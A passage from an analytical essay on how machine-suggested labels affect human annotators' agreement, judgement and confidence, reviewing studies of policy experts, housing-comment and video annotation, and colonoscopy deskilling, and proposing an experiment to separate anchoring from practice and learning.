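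The average agreement between analysts also comes from only two pairs, which changed in opposite directions. With the warning, one pair's kappa rose from 0.72 to 0.79, while the other's fell from 0.69 to 0.59, below the 0.65 it had reached without any suggestions. The warning may have made the second pair think more independently, or those plans may have been harder.

I see no sign in the first-stage topic lists that the warning helped. Seven of the 11 topics (64%) on the warned pair's list overlapped with the model's, compared with three of eight (38%) for the pair who had suggestions but no warning and four of 15 (27%) for the unaided pair. Each list came from two people, so I would not conclude that the warning backfired.

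Suggestions alone did not save the analysts time in either stage. In the first, the unaided pair took about 384 seconds per plan, and the pair given suggestions without a warning took almost exactly as long. Analysts reportedly felt compelled to check the model's labels against their own judgement. People who had stopped trusting themselves would have less reason to check, though someone unsure of her own reading might also check several times.

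Akter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between conditions in how often analysts applied each of the 13 topics, and concluded that analysts were not relying too heavily on the AI. But this result can still be consistent with anchoring, because analysts can follow a model closely without changing their totals. If an analyst working alone would find "Attendance" in plans 1, 2 and 3, and the model finds it in plans 2, 3 and 4, she will count three plans whether or not she follows the model. Following it would not affect her estimate of how common the topic is, but it would change which schools she identifies as working on attendance.

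The comparison was also too imprecise to rule out large changes in the totals. Unaided analysts applied "Academic Assessments" to about 20% of the passages. Given the margin of error, the true rate with suggestions could be from about 8% to 34%.

### The same annotators with and without suggestions

*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) compared two rounds of annotation by the same people. The annotators labelled social media comments about the housing market, recording how much concern each comment expressed, which factors it linked to affordability, and what its author thought was making things better or worse. They worked alone in the first round and corrected a language model's labels in the second.

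Agreement was much higher in the second round. The annotators also used the labels in different proportions and combined them differently. The model's labels showed no similar shifts, although they should have if the second set of comments had simply been about different things.

Practice is harder to rule out, because the annotators always did the unaided round first. By the second round they knew the categories better, which may have increased agreement even without suggestions. A second group that did both rounds unaided would show how much of the change came from practice.

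Francis and colleagues interpret the convergence as "an erosion of human subjectivity". This fairly describes the labels, which differed less between annotators, but the annotators' own judgements may not have converged. Someone can accept the label "interest rates" because it is defensible and already on the screen, while still believing that the comment is mainly about rents.

The video study from the section on live labelling controls better for practice, because half of the 18 annotators began with suggestions and half without. Each person labelled five videos with suggestions and five without, according to an earlier version of the paper, *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025). With suggestions, the average time fell from 190 to 146 seconds, the 23% saving reported earlier. Agreement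 between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

This rise is fairly small, and it may have happened without annotators deferring much to the machine. They had to decide when one event ended and another began, and two people who see the same event may place the boundary a few seconds apart for no particular reason. If both accept the machine's boundary, their labels match without either changing her mind about what happened. The 2026 version of the paper, by Gutiérrez and colleagues, also concludes that the suggestions mainly standardised boundaries.

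The evidence that people kept their own judgement about content is weaker than it looks. Aided and unaided labels matched the annotators' consensus about equally well (0.64 and 0.63), and the earlier version concludes that suggestions did not distort people's judgement. But the consensus combined the labels of all six people who labelled each video, three of whom had seen suggestions. If the suggestions biased those three in the same direction, they would have shifted the consensus too. It would be fairer to compare both groups with a consensus of unaided annotators, excluding each unaided annotator's own labels from the consensus used to judge her. The later version is more cautious and calls the study a pilot.

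### When people prefer the machine's label for good reason

Moving towards a machine's labels is sensible when they are better, and annotators noticed this before language models were in common use. In *Applying Cooperative Machine Learning to Speed Up the Annotation of Social Signals*, Wagner, Baur and colleagues (2018) asked experienced annotators to relabel some recordings they had already labelled by hand, this time using a tool that could learn from labels for part of a recording and complete the rest. The annotators marked speech and fillers, which are sounds such as "uh-huh" and "hmm".

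The annotators were surprised by how accurate the tool was and judged some of its detections to be more precise than their own earlier work. A program applies the same rule to every fraction of a second, but Wagner and colleagues suggest that people get tired and, when listening for meaning, filter out sounds that don't matter to it.

But the annotators also noticed that the tool sometimes marked a filler at the beginning or end of an utterance where there was none. Wagner and colleagues explain that words like "yeah" and "okay" can be either fillers or ordinary speech, and that telling them apart often requires understanding the conversation. So although the annotators admired the tool's precision, they still trusted their own understanding of what people were saying. Measuring only how closely their labels matched the tool's would not have shown this.

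These were the annotators' impressions, given to the people who had built the tool. The annotators were also hearing the recordings for at least the second time, which may account for some of the improvement they noticed. Fourteen students who tried the tool in a university class had a similar opinion. They found its labels generally more precise than their own, except when speech and laughter occurred together, and they reported losing concentration even in a session of less than an hour.

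### Four explanations for greater agreement

Anchoring, learning from better labels, practice and loss of confidence in one's own judgement could each make annotators' labels more alike. These causes differ mainly in how we would expect annotators to label once the suggestions are removed.

| Explanation | Labels after the suggestions are removed | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Return roughly to where they were | Wrong suggestions attract people as well as right ones |
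| Learning from better labels | Stay changed | Unaided accuracy improves against an answer key |
| Practice | Stay changed | People who never saw suggestions change in the same way |
| Lost trust in oneself | May stay changed or return | Confidence in one's own labels falls |

We can infer little from agreement alone, because annotators who see machine suggestions can agree more often without learning anything or losing confidence. Suppose two annotators working separately choose the same label for 55 of 100 items. They then see the machine's labels, and each accepts them without much thought on a random half of the items, perhaps only to save effort. Both will accept the machine's label on about 25 items, where they are certain to agree. If they still agree on 55% of the other 75, their total rises to about 66.

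Practice can't explain the average difference in the video study, because the order was balanced, but it could explain part of what happened in the housing study. Learning is plausible for the sound recordings, where annotators could replay a passage and hear that the tool was right. Anchoring fits the policy experts' results best, though the pattern would be the same if the suggestions acted as reminders only while they were visible. I see no direct evidence of lost trust in any of these studies, but this is only weakly reassuring because none used a test that was likely to detect it.

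### Working unaided afterwards

The policy study includes a very small test of whether GPT-4's labels still influence experts who can no longer see them. The third and fourth experts coded a transcript unaided after working with GPT-4's labels on another one. Their unaided agreement with GPT-4 averaged 44.3%, compared with 43.4% for the two who worked unaided first. If seeing the labels had changed how they read the next transcript, the gap should have been larger.

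This is limited evidence, from two people who had used suggestions on one transcript. The experts were also coding different documents, and those who worked unaided first had received suggestions in the earlier, topic-listing stage, so there was no group without previous exposure. Still, the evidence suggests that even a very large shift, like the fourth expert's, can disappear quickly. It doesn't show whether she felt less sure without the labels. Confidence can stay changed after people stop using an AI, as it did in Li's experiment among those who received no feedback.

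The school and housing studies can't provide a similar test because their unaided work came first, but the video study could. Half of its annotators worked unaided after using suggestions, and Gutiérrez and colleagues have released anonymised records of the annotators' work. Someone could check whether the annotators who used suggestions first placed their unaided boundaries closer to those the machine would have suggested than the annotators who started unaided did. Practice might make the suggestions-first group faster, but there is no obvious reason it would move them towards boundaries they had never seen.

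The best-known evidence that people perform worse after working with AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

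A fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth, would matter a great deal to patients. But the study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so changes in workload or in the patients who came for unaided examinations could have contributed to the fall. The detection rate also doesn't measure how confident the doctors felt. They may have doubted themselves more, or been just as confident and searched less carefully.

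I think this result has limited bearing on ordinary coding. A doctor performing a colonoscopy has to spot small polyps in a moving image, and nothing alerts her if she misses one. If she is used to software pointing them out, she may search less thoroughly when it is off. A person coding customer messages is shown each message and has to label it. She may choose the wrong label, but she is unlikely to overlook the message.

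The comparison with colonoscopy is closer for some kinds of labelling. Counting dolphins in live video also involves looking for things that appear briefly, and so, to a lesser degree, does finding every topic in a long transcript. The policy experts who received GPT-4's list added few topics of their own. If they had then found fewer topics in new interviews, working without help, than colleagues who had never used the list, the result would be much more like the colonoscopy one. Nobody seems to have tested this.

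An experiment could have one group of annotators code a first batch alone, a second with the model's suggestions and a third alone again, while a comparison group codes all three alone. The model would label every batch, but only the first group would see its labels, and only for the second batch. Suppose agreement with the model goes from 45% to 70% and then to 55% in the first group, and from 45% to 47% and then to 49% in the comparison group. Practice would account for about four points of the first group's ten-point rise, and exposure to the suggestions for about six. Checking the labels against an answer key would show whether those six points made the coding more accurate. Confidence ratings in the first and third batches would show whether annotators had also become less sure of their own coding, which could happen even if their labels had gone back to where they started.
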